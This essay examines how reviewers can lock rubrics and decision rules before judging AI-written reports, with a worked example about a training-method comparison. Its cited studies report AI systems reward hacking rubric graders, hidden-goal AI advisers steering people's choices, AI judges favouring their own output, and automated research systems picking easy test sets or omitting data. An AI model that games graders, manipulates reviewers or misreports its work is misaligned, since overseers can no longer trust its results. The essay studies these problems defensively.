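Locking the criteria prevents justified changes as well as those that happen because the output has misled the reviewer. Suppose reviewers may change their criteria after reading. Let *q* be the share of changes caused by persuasion, *H* the average harm from such a change, and *G* the average gain from a justified one. On average, each change is then worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qH*. Locking the criteria makes this zero, so it is the better choice when

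*qH* > (1 − *q*)*G*

Suppose that a change caused by persuasion leaves the engineer's company with ten days of cleaning up after a bad tool (*H* = 10), while a justified change saves the team two days of redoing a sound report (*G* = 2). If 30% of changes come from persuasion (*q* = 0.3), the left side is 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the right side is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Allowing changes would lose 1.6 days per change on average, so she should lock her criteria, even though most of her changes would have been justified.

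The two sides are equal when *q* = *G*/(*G* + *H*), which is one in six here. If the harm were no greater than the gain, she should lock only if more than half of the changes came from persuasion.

Nobody seems to have measured *q*, and the proper-noun rule shows how difficult that would be. Two people watching the same developer change "all" to "most" could disagree about whether the change was justified. Some changes also reflect neither persuasion nor learning, since people's scores vary even when they see the same idea twice. Measuring *q* would be harder still with a novice reviewer, because her first criteria are likely to be worse, so she has more to gain from changing them, but she is probably also easier to persuade.

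She could also let a colleague decide which changes to allow. Suppose he blocks 80% of the changes caused by persuasion but also 25% of the justified ones. Out of every 100 changes she proposes, 6 of the 30 caused by persuasion would get through and waste 60 days, while 52.5 of the 70 justified ones would get through and save 105. The company would gain 45 days overall, whereas it would gain nothing if she locked the criteria and lose 160 days if she allowed every change. This result depends on the colleague being good at telling the two kinds apart. If he blocked half of each, the company would lose 80 days, so locking the criteria would be better.

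She could also let herself add reasons to reject the report, but no reasons to accept it. Arguments for accepting a flawed report are unlikely to persuade her to add a criterion that the report fails, and she could still act on an unexpected fault, such as a tool slowing everything down. However, she would wrongly reject more reports, and a reviewer who disliked a report's conclusion could abuse the rule. It suits decisions where wrongly accepting a report is much worse than wrongly rejecting one.

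### Learning from other reports first

Another answer to the objection is to learn from one set of outputs and judge a different set. Machine-learning researchers do something similar when they test a model on examples kept out of its training. The engineer could read some older reports, revise her rubric as often as she likes, and lock it before opening the new report, so that the new report's arguments could not influence it.

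One developer who used EvalGen regretted choosing criteria first and thought the tool should make everyone look at "at least 20 examples first". *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built to let people refine their criteria on a small part of their data and, once they are satisfied, apply them to all of it.

In their study, 15 practitioners at one company ran 131 evaluations with the tool. When they scored outputs one at a time, 37% of their refinements made a definition more specific. One person first asked for an "inclusive" email about an office party and later specified words such as "holiday" and "festive". Vague standards leave more room for excuses, so this kind of change should make the criteria harder to reinterpret later.

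However, criteria can become too specific to the sample. One participant judging summaries of news articles wrote that a summary should describe the dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with its price and date. That criterion is useless for any other article. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people a variety of tasks to prevent this. The engineer should likewise read reports about different tools, including some that turned out to be wrong. If she reads only polished reports by the same agent, she might start to treat its habits as signs of good work before she opens the report she has to judge.

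The sample also has to be large enough. If a problem occurs in a share *f* of reports, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* reports is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a problem that affects one report in ten, the chance is 88% with twenty reports and 27% with three. For a problem that affects one in fifty, it is 33% with twenty reports. Twenty short lists of names take a few minutes to read, but twenty forty-page reports would take weeks, so the engineer will probably have to rely on a few reports and a colleague's memory of past failures.

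Even after reading a sample of outputs, an evaluator won't think of every criterion. The two developers who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found this very useful, but people who grade first can still refine their criteria afterwards. Because she has read a sample, she will want to make fewer justified changes later, so locking the criteria does less harm, but it still does some.

### Changing the rule for the next report

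The engineer could also change the criteria, but only for future reports. She would judge the current report by the rubric she wrote beforehand and note what she would like to change. Lee and colleagues propose something similar, which is to turn the weaknesses that scientists noticed into new rubric items.

If an evaluator applies changes to her criteria only to later reports, a persuasive report loses most of the benefit of changing her mind. The delay also gives the effect of its arguments time to fade. A change that still seems sensible after a few weeks, and to colleagues who never read the report, is more likely to be good. But a bad change that survives will affect every later report, so someone should still check each change.

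Waiting until next year to change a criterion works less well when a teacher has a whole batch of reports to mark. If she discovers after ten of fifty reports that a criterion is wrong, it would be odd to apply it to the other forty. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers often update a rubric as they discover common mistakes, and regrade the work they have already marked. Regrading treats everyone alike, and one persuasive report has less influence if the new criterion also has to make sense for the other forty-nine. But the teacher still knows which students the change will help, so regrading protects less well against favouritism than waiting does.

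Saving rubric changes for the next report works worst when a decision comes up only once. The company may never commission another report on this tool, so a better rubric for next time helps little if the current one would lead the engineer to reject sound work. She could leave the tool switched off and give the amended rubric to a colleague who has not read the report, leaving out her scores and the report's arguments for the change. He would have to decide whether the new criterion was reasonable before he read the report. That would delay the decision beyond Friday, and if the tool is as good as her team hopes, sabotage could go unnoticed in the meantime.

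## What do fixed criteria leave unprotected?

Fixing the criteria and the decision rule protects the weights and the pass mark, but the engineer still chooses the item scores after reading the report and can override the total. The standard may also be too easy if the agent under review, or a similar model, writes her rubric. And if developers train agents to score well on rubrics like hers, high scores will gradually become less informative.

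### Item scores

One way to protect the item scores is to make every item too clear to argue about. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether clear items stop AI judges from favouring their own work. Twelve models followed instructions a program can check, such as using no commas, and wrote code that had to pass a set of tests. The same models then judged whether each answer met each requirement.

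The researchers counted how often a judge marked a requirement as met when the answer had failed it. An unbiased judge would make this mistake equally often with its own answers and those of unrelated models. On the coding tasks, eight of the twelve judges clearly made it more often with their own answers, and six made it at least 50% more often. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make it with its own code, but it judged 97% of the requirements correctly, so these mistakes were few. A strong model's errors are harder to spot, which explains some but not all of the gap. On the simpler instructions, the bias was clear for only two judges.

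Pombal and colleagues also used rubrics that doctors had written for medical conversations. Many items in these rubrics are a matter of opinion. Self-preference moved some models' overall scores by up to about 10 points out of 100. It was weaker on items about following instructions than on items about communication. Clear items therefore seem to reduce the bias without removing it.

Changing how many items the judge sees at once doesn't solve the problem either. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that an AI judge's verdict on one item can depend on which other items are on the list, and that only a third of samples got fully consistent verdicts when the list varied. That is a reason to score items one at a time, but Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges did so.

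AI judges may also favour AI writing in general. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared one-page plans for eight research projects. For each project, a researcher who worked on the topic wrote one plan, and three AI models wrote one each. Four scientists and two newer AI models scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 on four aspects, without knowing who had written them.

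The scientists gave the human plans an average of 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51. Claude Opus 4.8 gave them 3.59 and 4.47, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave them 3.47 and 4.41. The table shows how much higher each reviewer scored the AI plans than the human ones:

| Aspect | Scientists | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | +0.1 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| Choice of methods | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
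| Planning of data and tools | +0.2 | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risks | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.7 |

All the reviewers scored the human plans about the same on average, so they disagreed mainly about the AI plans. Nobody knows what scores the plans deserved, and the four scientists, who co-wrote the study, often disagreed with each other. So the AI reviewers may have been partly right. But they gave the AI plans nearly full marks for clarity and scored them higher on every other aspect too. If the engineer asks a model to score her report, she should expect a generous score.

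### From AI judges to human reviewers

These studies provide little evidence about how biased a human reviewer would be, or in which direction. The scientists in the study by Liu and colleagues had the same rubric as the AI reviewers and did not share their preference. Self-preference is also a poor model of the engineer's problem, because she didn't write the report.

Models are also unreliable substitutes for people in persuasion experiments. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had an AI with a hidden goal try to steer the decisions of both people and other models. No single model predicted people's decisions well, because each model's choices varied too little across runs. Averages over several models came closer, but many differences remained. Experiments on AI judges can therefore suggest weaknesses to look for in people, but they can't replace experiments on people.

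A fixed rubric may also favour AI writing through criteria such as spelling and register. In a small study, *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed scores that three university students of Korean gave to 6 school essays and 24 AI essays, using a fixed 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. The AI essays scored 18.35 points higher on average, and two criteria, spelling conventions and suitable register, accounted for 44.7% of the gap. AI essays received full marks for spelling in every rating and for register in 70 of 72. The school essays scored highest, or tied for highest, on creativity and natural phrasing, where the raters agreed least.

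This may not be bias, since the AI essays probably had better spelling. But when nearly all AI work gets full marks on a criterion, that criterion lowers the standard for everything else. The engineer's original rubric gives up to 4 of its 32 points for clear writing, and the pass mark is 22. If every AI report gets those 4 points, it needs only 18 of the other 28 to pass, or 64% of the points instead of 69%. She would do better to leave clarity out of the total, or to make it a minimum requirement that earns no points.

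### Who should write the rubric?

The engineer might ask a model to write her rubric, since it knows more statistics than she does. In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) tested how model-written rubrics affect scores. They collected 282 questions that patients and relatives had sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. Cancer doctors wrote rubrics for the answers, with AI help in polishing and merging them. GPT-5 wrote its own set from the same guidelines and sample answers. The researchers then scored 22 models with both sets.

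Scores were 17.9 points higher on average under GPT-5's rubrics. Grok-4's score rose from 80.4% to 95.2%, the highest of all. But 18 of the 22 models moved by at most one place in the rankings.

A model-written rubric may therefore be good enough for picking the best of several reports. But the engineer has one report and a pass mark. Suppose a hospital accepts any model that scores at least 80%. The best open-source model scored 66.3% under the doctors' rubrics, so it fails. If model-written rubrics raise its score by the average amount, it gets 84.2% and passes with the same answers. The hospital could raise the pass mark, but it would need the doctors' rubrics to know by how much.

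Model-written criteria can also be worse than human-written ones for telling good answers from bad. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write yes-or-no criteria from a request alone, without seeing any answers. AI judges using these criteria picked the better of two answers 27 percentage points more often than judges using model-written ones. The models also saw only the request, so the gap reflects who wrote the criteria rather than when they were written. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary work, because the researchers chose difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), concludes that model-written rubrics favour features such as format and length, and neglect safety and feasibility.

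The agent that wrote the report is an especially poor choice to write the rubric. If it never thought to test the monitoring tool against an agent that knows about the monitor, it probably won't think to require that test in the rubric. Its report could then get full marks on a rubric with the same gap. An agent that wanted approval could also choose requirements it already expected to meet.

A closely related model may have many of the same blind spots. The direct evidence is about judging rather than writing rubrics. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that AI judges favoured models trained on data from a related model. The bias averaged 23.6% when the judge had generated the data itself, 8.9% when another model in its series had, and 2.8% when the data came from a different series. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also reports that judges can favour models from their own family. PanCanBench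 shows no clear sign of such favouritism in rubric writing, since Grok-4 came first under GPT-5's rubrics, which seem to have been too easy for all the models.

### Rubrics as a training target

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans this way. Another model extracted a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan from each of a set of published papers. The model in training wrote eight plans for each goal, and a frozen copy of the original model graded them against the ten requirements, which the model in training never saw. The reward was the share of requirements a plan met, minus a penalty if the plan was too long. Training made the model more likely to write plans like those that scored above the average of the eight for the same goal.

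Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, although they usually found the original model's plans more feasible. They also rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan, so a model can write useful criteria when working from an expert's finished paper.

The improvement did not last throughout training. After about 120 steps, the grader's scores kept rising, but a stronger grader's scores no longer kept pace. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, and the researchers used the version from step 100 for their main results. Hiding the rubrics from the writing model did not prevent this, because a model can learn what a grader tends to reward without seeing the rubrics.

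A fixed rubric loses value under this kind of training because it covers only part of what people want and graders make mistakes. Early on, a model can raise its score by doing better work. As those improvements run out, more of the gains come from the grader's mistakes, or from meeting listed requirements at the expense of unlisted ones.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both effects in models that answered medical and scientific questions. They had three stronger models check the rubric items for which a model had begun to get credit. With a weak grader on medical questions, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

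The strong grader did not solve the problem of unlisted requirements. When the three stronger models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's to the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

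A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, while under 9% went to checking whether statements were true or to ruling something out. The link is only a correlation, and people did not make the overall comparisons. But PanCanBench shows a similar mismatch, since o3 scored highest under the doctors' rubrics yet made factual errors more often than other OpenAI models. The engineer's rubric could have the same weakness if it mostly lists things a report should include.

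The engineer could check whether her rubric is becoming a worse measure of the work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes tracking whether two graders' scores move apart during training. This is a better test than looking for a constant gap, because a gap that grows can't be explained by one grader being consistently more lenient. To apply it, she could ask an expert to re-mark a few reports each month. If her scores keep rising and the expert's do not, the agents are probably getting better at satisfying her rubric faster than they are improving at the work.

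### Replacing items that everyone passes

Some items stop being useful even if nobody exploits them. In the training method that Goel and colleagues used, the model learns from how far each plan's reward *r* is above or below the group's average reward *μ*. If all eight plans get full marks on an item, that item adds the same amount to *r* and *μ*, so it has no effect on *r* − *μ*. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training a model to write long research answers, makes the related point that fixed rubrics do not adapt when a model starts to behave in new ways.

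Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, tested a cautious way of updating rubrics while training a small model to write video scripts. Another model could replace a rubric item only when every current script got full marks on it, and the new item was about a remaining difference between the scripts. Replacements that targeted flaws worked best, raising final scores by 3.82 points out of 100 over fixed rubrics, compared with 1.98 for replacements that rewarded good qualities. Human readers who did not know which model had written each script also tended to prefer those from the flaw-based method.

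Updating rubrics did not always help. Tian and colleagues adapted two other updating methods, including the one from *DR Tulu*, and both produced lower scores than the corresponding fixed rubrics. They had designed the winning method themselves, and the other two may do better on the tasks they were made for. But the result suggests that replacing items that still separate good work from bad can do more harm than leaving a rubric alone.

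Tian and colleagues wrote new items after seeing the scripts and applied them to the same scripts. That does little harm in training, where the scores only rank a group of scripts and nobody has a favourite. The engineer shouldn't copy this timing when deciding about one report, because it would bring back the freedom that fixed criteria are meant to remove. She could set a rule in advance that any item the last ten reports all passed will be replaced by a harder one, starting with the next report.

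### Replies that challenge the verdict

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, found that two older AI judges rarely changed their verdicts when neutrally asked to reconsider, but reversed 49% of them when the researchers argued for the other answer. The engineer would expose herself to similar pressure if she sent the agent her scores and asked for a reply. As with changes to her criteria, she should accept only corrections that a colleague can confirm, in this case from the raw results.

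### Items that need no explanation from the author

The engineer can write items that someone could check without reading the agent's arguments, which makes the scores harder to inflate through persuasion. For example, an item could be "the logs contain at least 50 sabotage attempts by an agent that knew about the monitor, and the tool flagged at least 40 of them". A colleague could count these without opening the report.

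Writing such items is harder than it looks. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, one doctor's rubric had an item noting that high-dose vitamin C is unproven against cancer. One AI grader gave an answer 0 out of 10 because the answer did not say this, and another gave the same answer 10 because it did not recommend the vitamin. The researchers found such problems by comparing the two graders' scores, and changed the item to require an explicit statement. The engineer could ask two colleagues to score an old report with her rubric, and rewrite any item they score differently.

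Deleting the items that people disagree about would be riskier. Pombal and colleagues found that dropping items on which AI judges often disagreed reduced self-preference. But if Park and Han had done the same, they would have lost creativity and natural phrasing, the qualities on which the school essays compared best. AI work may also nearly always do well on the items that are easiest to check. When an important item can't be made objective, the engineer should keep it and get a second opinion.

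### A second reader

A second reader helps most if they score the report without seeing the first reader's marks. Suppose each reader would accept 40% of flawed reports and 90% of sound ones, and the company requires both to accept. If their mistakes are independent, the company would accept 16% of flawed reports instead of 40%, but reject 19% of sound ones instead of 10%.

The real gain will probably be smaller, because a misleading argument may persuade both readers. At worst, they make all the same mistakes and the second reader adds nothing. The company can make their mistakes less similar by giving the second reader only the methods and raw results. It should also choose someone who knows the subject. When Pombal and colleagues combined the votes of five AI judges from different families, self-preference fell but did not disappear, and the judges' quality mattered more than their variety.

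Two competent readers will disagree fairly often even when they apply the same fixed criteria. In PanCanBench, two cancer doctors independently applied the same detailed rubrics, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. The company needs to decide how it will handle disagreements before the two readers start. For a tool meant to catch sabotage, the safest rule is to keep the tool switched off until a third person has reviewed the disputed items.

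### Warnings during a conversation

If the engineer questions the agent, another model could watch the conversation and warn her privately. Wachowiak and colleagues tested this with 120 people who got advice from an AI on decisions such as whom to hire and where to invest. Some of the AIs had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to choose the weaker candidate. These AIs succeeded 65.4% of the time without a second model watching and 30.4% of the time with one. The second model was weaker than the AI it watched and could not block anything.

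The warnings also made people warier of honest advice. People advised by AIs without a hidden goal made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often when the second model was present. In the hiring task, the second model too often misclassified an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. Its protective effect was also smallest in that task, and was not statistically clear.

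Whether warnings are worthwhile depends on how often the AI is misleading. If it is misleading in a share *m* of conversations, warnings prevent a bad decision in about 0.35*m* of all conversations and spoil a good one in about 0.086(1 − *m*). If both mistakes are equally harmful, warnings do more good than harm when *m* is above about 20%. If a bad decision does ten times as much harm as a spoiled one, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. These thresholds assume that the averages from four short tasks also apply to the engineer's work.

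The misleading AIs in the experiment were trying to manipulate people, so the second model had manipulation to detect. The engineer's situation is different, because an agent that sincerely believes a wrong conclusion may give no such signs. It is unclear whether people responded to the content of the warnings or became more careful because something was watching. If the content matters, a useful warning would name the claim in doubt and the item it affects, so that the engineer could check the raw results before changing a score.

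## How should a reviewer fix criteria, and test whether it helps?

Suppose the engineer's next report comes from an agent that has compared a new method of training coding models with the company's current method, the baseline. The agent reports that models trained with the new method solve 64.8% of test problems, against 61.3% for the baseline, and recommends the new method for the company's next model.

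A reviewer has reason to be careful when an AI claims success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes a test in which recent models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had developed and the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

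The evidence on hiring, preregistration and AI advice suggests a seven-step procedure, listed below in order. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and some steps have better support than others.

### Practise on reports that nobody has to judge

The reviewer tests her draft rubric on a few old reports, some sound and some flawed, and checks whether the sound ones score higher on each item.

Many items may fail that check. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged AI-written legal work that the researchers had produced at three levels of quality. The lawyers scored some of it with rubrics written by legal experts and compared the rest in pairs, picking the better piece. On individual rubric items, work from two different levels got the same score in about three-quarters of comparisons. The better piece had the higher rubric total 54% of the time (counting ties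 as half), while lawyers who compared two pieces directly picked the better one 67% of the time.

This is partly unfair to rubrics. The better pieces tended to be longer, and length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' success above chance in direct comparisons. The rubrics may also have measured qualities other than those the researchers varied. Still, the engineer should replace an item that never separates good reports from bad ones, unless it checks for a rare and serious fault.

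### Write items that the evidence can settle

Her first draft includes the item "the comparison with the baseline is fair". An agent could defend almost any comparison as fair. Training methods have adjustable settings, and a new method can look better just because the agent tried many settings for it and few for the baseline. So she rewrites the item:

> The logs show that each run of the baseline got as much computing time as each run of the new method, and that the agent tried at least as many settings for the baseline.

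A colleague can check this by counting.

She can find other items by looking at how research done by AI goes wrong. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that run machine-learning projects from start to finish. Both sometimes used only part of the data they had been given, or made up new data, without disclosing it in the paper. One of them, The AI Scientist v2, could choose which test sets to use. When it could see the best previous score on each, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't. The engineer's team should therefore choose the test sets itself.

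The same researchers gave each system five finished experiments and let it pick the best. They then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst results during development had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked that experiment in 49% of trials, up from 0% before the swap. A system that chooses by test score will tend to report scores that are too high, because some of the high scores are due to luck. Both systems are from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but this fault is easy to check for.

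An agent can also mislead without making a recognisable mistake. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents analysed the same data and reached opposite conclusions. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics found no major errors in most of the analyses they checked, whichever conclusion the analyses reached. A reviewer who carefully read one such report would not have learned that another reasonable analysis gave the opposite answer. The engineer therefore adds an item on whether the agent planned its comparison before running it.

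A reviewer's criteria should include separate items for omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions of information. People may not have the same weakness, but a written list of what a report must contain is an obvious safeguard against it.

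The list of criteria should be short. UMD ADVANCE's *Constructing Clear Candidate Evaluation Criteria and Using Rubrics in Candidate Evaluation*, a guide for university hiring committees, recommends four to eight criteria, with examples of the evidence that counts for each. The engineer chooses five. The guide also recommends writing the criteria before evaluation begins, but it cites the police-chief experiment, so it adds little independent support for that advice.

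### Set the weights, the pass mark and the grounds for an override

She scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. She gives the most weight to the two faults that could most easily produce a false lead.

| Criterion | Weight | Earns 2 | Earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline had an equal chance | 3 | Equal computing time per run, and at least as many settings tried | One of the two |
| The lead repeats | 3 | Five or more runs of each method, with an average lead of at least 2 points | The same lead with three or four runs |
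| The agent kept the test data out of its tuning | 2 | It chose the settings for both methods on separate data | It did so for one method |
| The lead holds on the team's four test sets | 1 | Ahead on all four | Ahead on three |
| The record is complete | 1 | The plan is older than the runs, and the report covers every run | One of the two |

Everything else earns 0, including evidence she can't find. The maximum is 20 points and the pass mark is 14. A report also fails if it gets 0 on either of the first two criteria, because good marks elsewhere can't make up for an unfair comparison or a lead that might be luck.

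UMD ADVANCE advises committees to use scores as a basis for discussion, not as the only way to decide. That is reasonable when committee members can correct each other. But if an engineer reviewing a persuasive report alone treats her scores as open to discussion, she regains the discretion she is trying to give up. She therefore allows overrides only on grounds she has written down in advance. She may reject a passing report if she finds a serious fault that her rubric doesn't cover. She may accept a failing one only if a colleague confirms from the logs that an item was impossible to meet and that the report would otherwise have passed.

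### Give a dated copy to someone else

The reviewer sends the rubric to a colleague before the agent's report arrives, so the date shows that she wrote it first. Research plans have a better record when outsiders check them, which suggests that the colleague should also compare her verdict with the rubric.

She should not show the agent her weights and thresholds. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, warn that explanations matched to a person's own criteria can steer that person's decisions, especially when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible. An agent that knew she gave triple weight to a fair baseline could spend ten pages arguing that its baseline was fair. She should still tell it what work to do, which is to keep full logs, run each method at least five times and use the team's test sets.

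### Score the evidence before reading the agent's case

Like the forensic examiners, she first records her findings from the evidence. She scores all five items from the logs, the code and the raw results before the colleague gives her the report's summary and discussion.

Luo and colleagues provide some support for starting with the logs. They had an AI auditor look for four kinds of fault in AI-written research projects, half of which had the fault it was checking for. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. With the logs and code, it found more of the real faults (78%, up from 47%) and raised fewer false alarms (30%, down from 44%). A human engineer may not read logs as quickly as a model, but she also can't find a fault from the paper alone if the paper contains no trace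 of it.

Holding back the agent's case can make a reviewer less accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 points when the model was right, but did not clearly raise it when the model was wrong. People who worked on parts of each question without seeing the model's answers did not show this sign of overreliance, but on the questions the model got right, they were 25 points less accurate than the people who saw its answers. So the engineer should read the agent's case eventually, and correct a score if the case points her to something she missed in the logs.

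She should let the colleague decide what to hold back. In *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023) asked 798 people with hiring experience which facts about job applicants they wanted to see. People chose potentially biasing facts, such as a name or photograph, 33% of the time when choosing for themselves and 21% when choosing for somebody else. They also chose these facts less often when they had to request each one (22%) than when they had to tick the ones to leave out (32%). They chose less obviously biasing facts more often, and the summary of a report probably looks harmless too. The colleague can start with an empty folder and add only what the five items require.

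These are the engineer's scores:

| Criterion | What she finds | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance | Equal computing time, but 30 settings for the new method and 6 for the baseline | 1 | 3 |
| Repeated lead | Five runs each, with an average lead of 3.5 points | 2 | 6 |
| Test data kept out | The agent chose the settings for both methods by their test scores | 0 | 0 |
| Four test sets | Ahead on three, level on the fourth | 1 | 1 |
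| Complete record | The plan is older than the runs, and the report covers them all | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **12** |

### Apply the rule

The report has 12 points and needs 14, so she rejects it. The company keeps its current method for now, and she asks the agent to repeat the comparison with 30 settings for each method, chosen on separate data. The rejection means only that the agent has not yet shown that the new method is better, not that the method is worse.

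She does this before considering any changes, so that her log starts with the verdict under the original rubric.

### Log each change and apply it only to later reports

When she reads the agent's case, she finds two arguments against her rubric.

The agent argues that choosing settings by test score did no harm, because all the settings scored nearly the same. If that were true, it would be a good reason to drop the third criterion. The report would then score 12 out of 16, or 75%, and would pass if the engineer kept the pass mark at 70%. The colleague checks the logs and finds that the new method's scores varied by up to 4 points across its settings, more than the 3.5-point lead. He and the engineer refuse to drop the criterion.

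The agent also points out that both methods solved 99% of the problems in the fourth test set, so the new method had almost no room to do better. The colleague confirms this from the raw results. They **accept** the change, and from the next report on, the fourth criterion will ignore any test set on which the baseline solves more than 95% of the problems. This report keeps its score. The extra point would only have raised it to 13, so the delay doesn't change the outcome. If the point had changed the outcome, the engineer could have asked for an override on the grounds she had written down.

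For each proposal, the log records the date, the old and new wording, the source of the argument, and what the colleague checked and decided. After a year, the company could roughly estimate how many changes come from persuasion by counting the ones that agents argued for and that failed the check.

### When is the effort not worth it?

The procedure takes time, and a simple calculation shows how much it can justify. Suppose 40% of reports are flawed, accepting a flawed one wastes ten days, and rejecting a sound one wastes two. If fixing criteria cuts false acceptance by 15 percentage points and raises false rejection by 5, it saves

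0.4 × 0.15 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.54 days

per report, or a little over four hours. A rubric that takes a day to write isn't worth it for one such report, but it could be for ten similar ones. If a mistake would waste only one day, even an hour may be too much.

Fixed criteria are also a poor fit for exploratory work. If the engineer asks an agent for twenty ideas for new training methods, she doesn't yet know what a good answer looks like, and a bad idea wastes only the minute it takes to read. Fixed criteria could make her throw out the most surprising ideas. If she only needs the best of several drafts, comparing them in pairs may work better than scoring each one against a rubric. The lawyers took about 2 minutes for each comparison and nearly 5 for each rubric score.

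A reviewer can test some outputs directly. Kirgis and colleagues list many AI research tasks that an automatic check can score, such as making a small language model train faster. The engineer's case is similar. If the company can train models with both methods in a day, she will learn more from a new comparison run by someone other than the agent than from any amount of marking. She should still decide beforehand what result would convince her, but she can do that in one sentence.

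### The nearest published experiments

As of December 2026, a search found no published experiment that randomized whether people fixed criteria before reviewing AI work, and then measured their mistakes. Two studies each have part of what such an experiment needs.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2025), in *The Effect of Presetting Decision-Making Criteria by Humans on AI Reliance*, had people predict students' grades from their profiles with help from an AI. Before seeing the AI's prediction, people chose the features they thought most important. The system then showed them the prediction of a model that fitted their choice, picked from a set of about equally accurate models that used different features. The researchers report that this led to more balanced reliance on the AI. But according to the study's Japanese abstract, people repeated the process with different criteria before making a final decision,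 so they did not commit to any. The system also adapted to their criteria, and they had no written work to review.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) comes closer in method. Students in a data science course at an American university had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for a data analysis, and then GPT-4.1 gave each student eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had designed four to be bad: one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal. In the main comparison, which involved 129 students, some only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write down why.

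| | Accepted flawed suggestions | Accepted sound suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 65% | 81% |
| Decision with a written reason | 41% | 86% |

This is a large improvement, and it did not make students reject good advice. It also counts slightly against the view that people can always find a reason for what they want to accept, since these students wrote their reasons after reading the suggestions. But perhaps they had no strong wish to accept the suggestions and were mainly clicking through. Many of their reasons were superficial, and they still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions.

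*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a third study, a preregistered pilot that is still only planned. Fifty students will lock in their own review of a piece of research. Some will then see AI feedback, while the others continue without it for the same length of time. Because every student will record a review first, the pilot will not show the effect of doing so.

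### A test that a team could run

A team could combine the strengths of these studies. It would need short reports with known faults, which it could make by copying sound reports and planting one flaw in each copy. Some flaws should be false statements and others omissions.

The team then has to check that the flaws matter. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can spot flaws in experiments, offers a good way to do this. Human reviewers saw the original and altered designs side by side and chose the sounder one, without knowing what had changed. After choosing, they were told what the flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential. The team should also have experts check the originals, or it may count a justified rejection of an original as a mistake.

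Next, the team assigns reviewers at random to one of four groups:

| | Methods and results only | With a persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Criteria and decision rule written first** | Group A | Group B |
| **Criteria and decision rule written after reading** | Group C | Group D |

All four groups spend the same time writing a rubric, so any difference between the rows comes from the timing. But the students' results suggest that writing anything at all may make people more careful. To find out whether the procedure beats its current practice, the team would therefore need a fifth group that reviews reports in the usual way.

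A model can write the explanations, instructed to argue that the report is sound whether or not it is. In some of them, it should also argue for changing the criteria that reviewers are most likely to set. The hiring experiments did not include this kind of pressure.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when they also saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. A team with enough reviewers could therefore add groups who read a neutral explanation, to separate the effect of persuasion from that of having any explanation.

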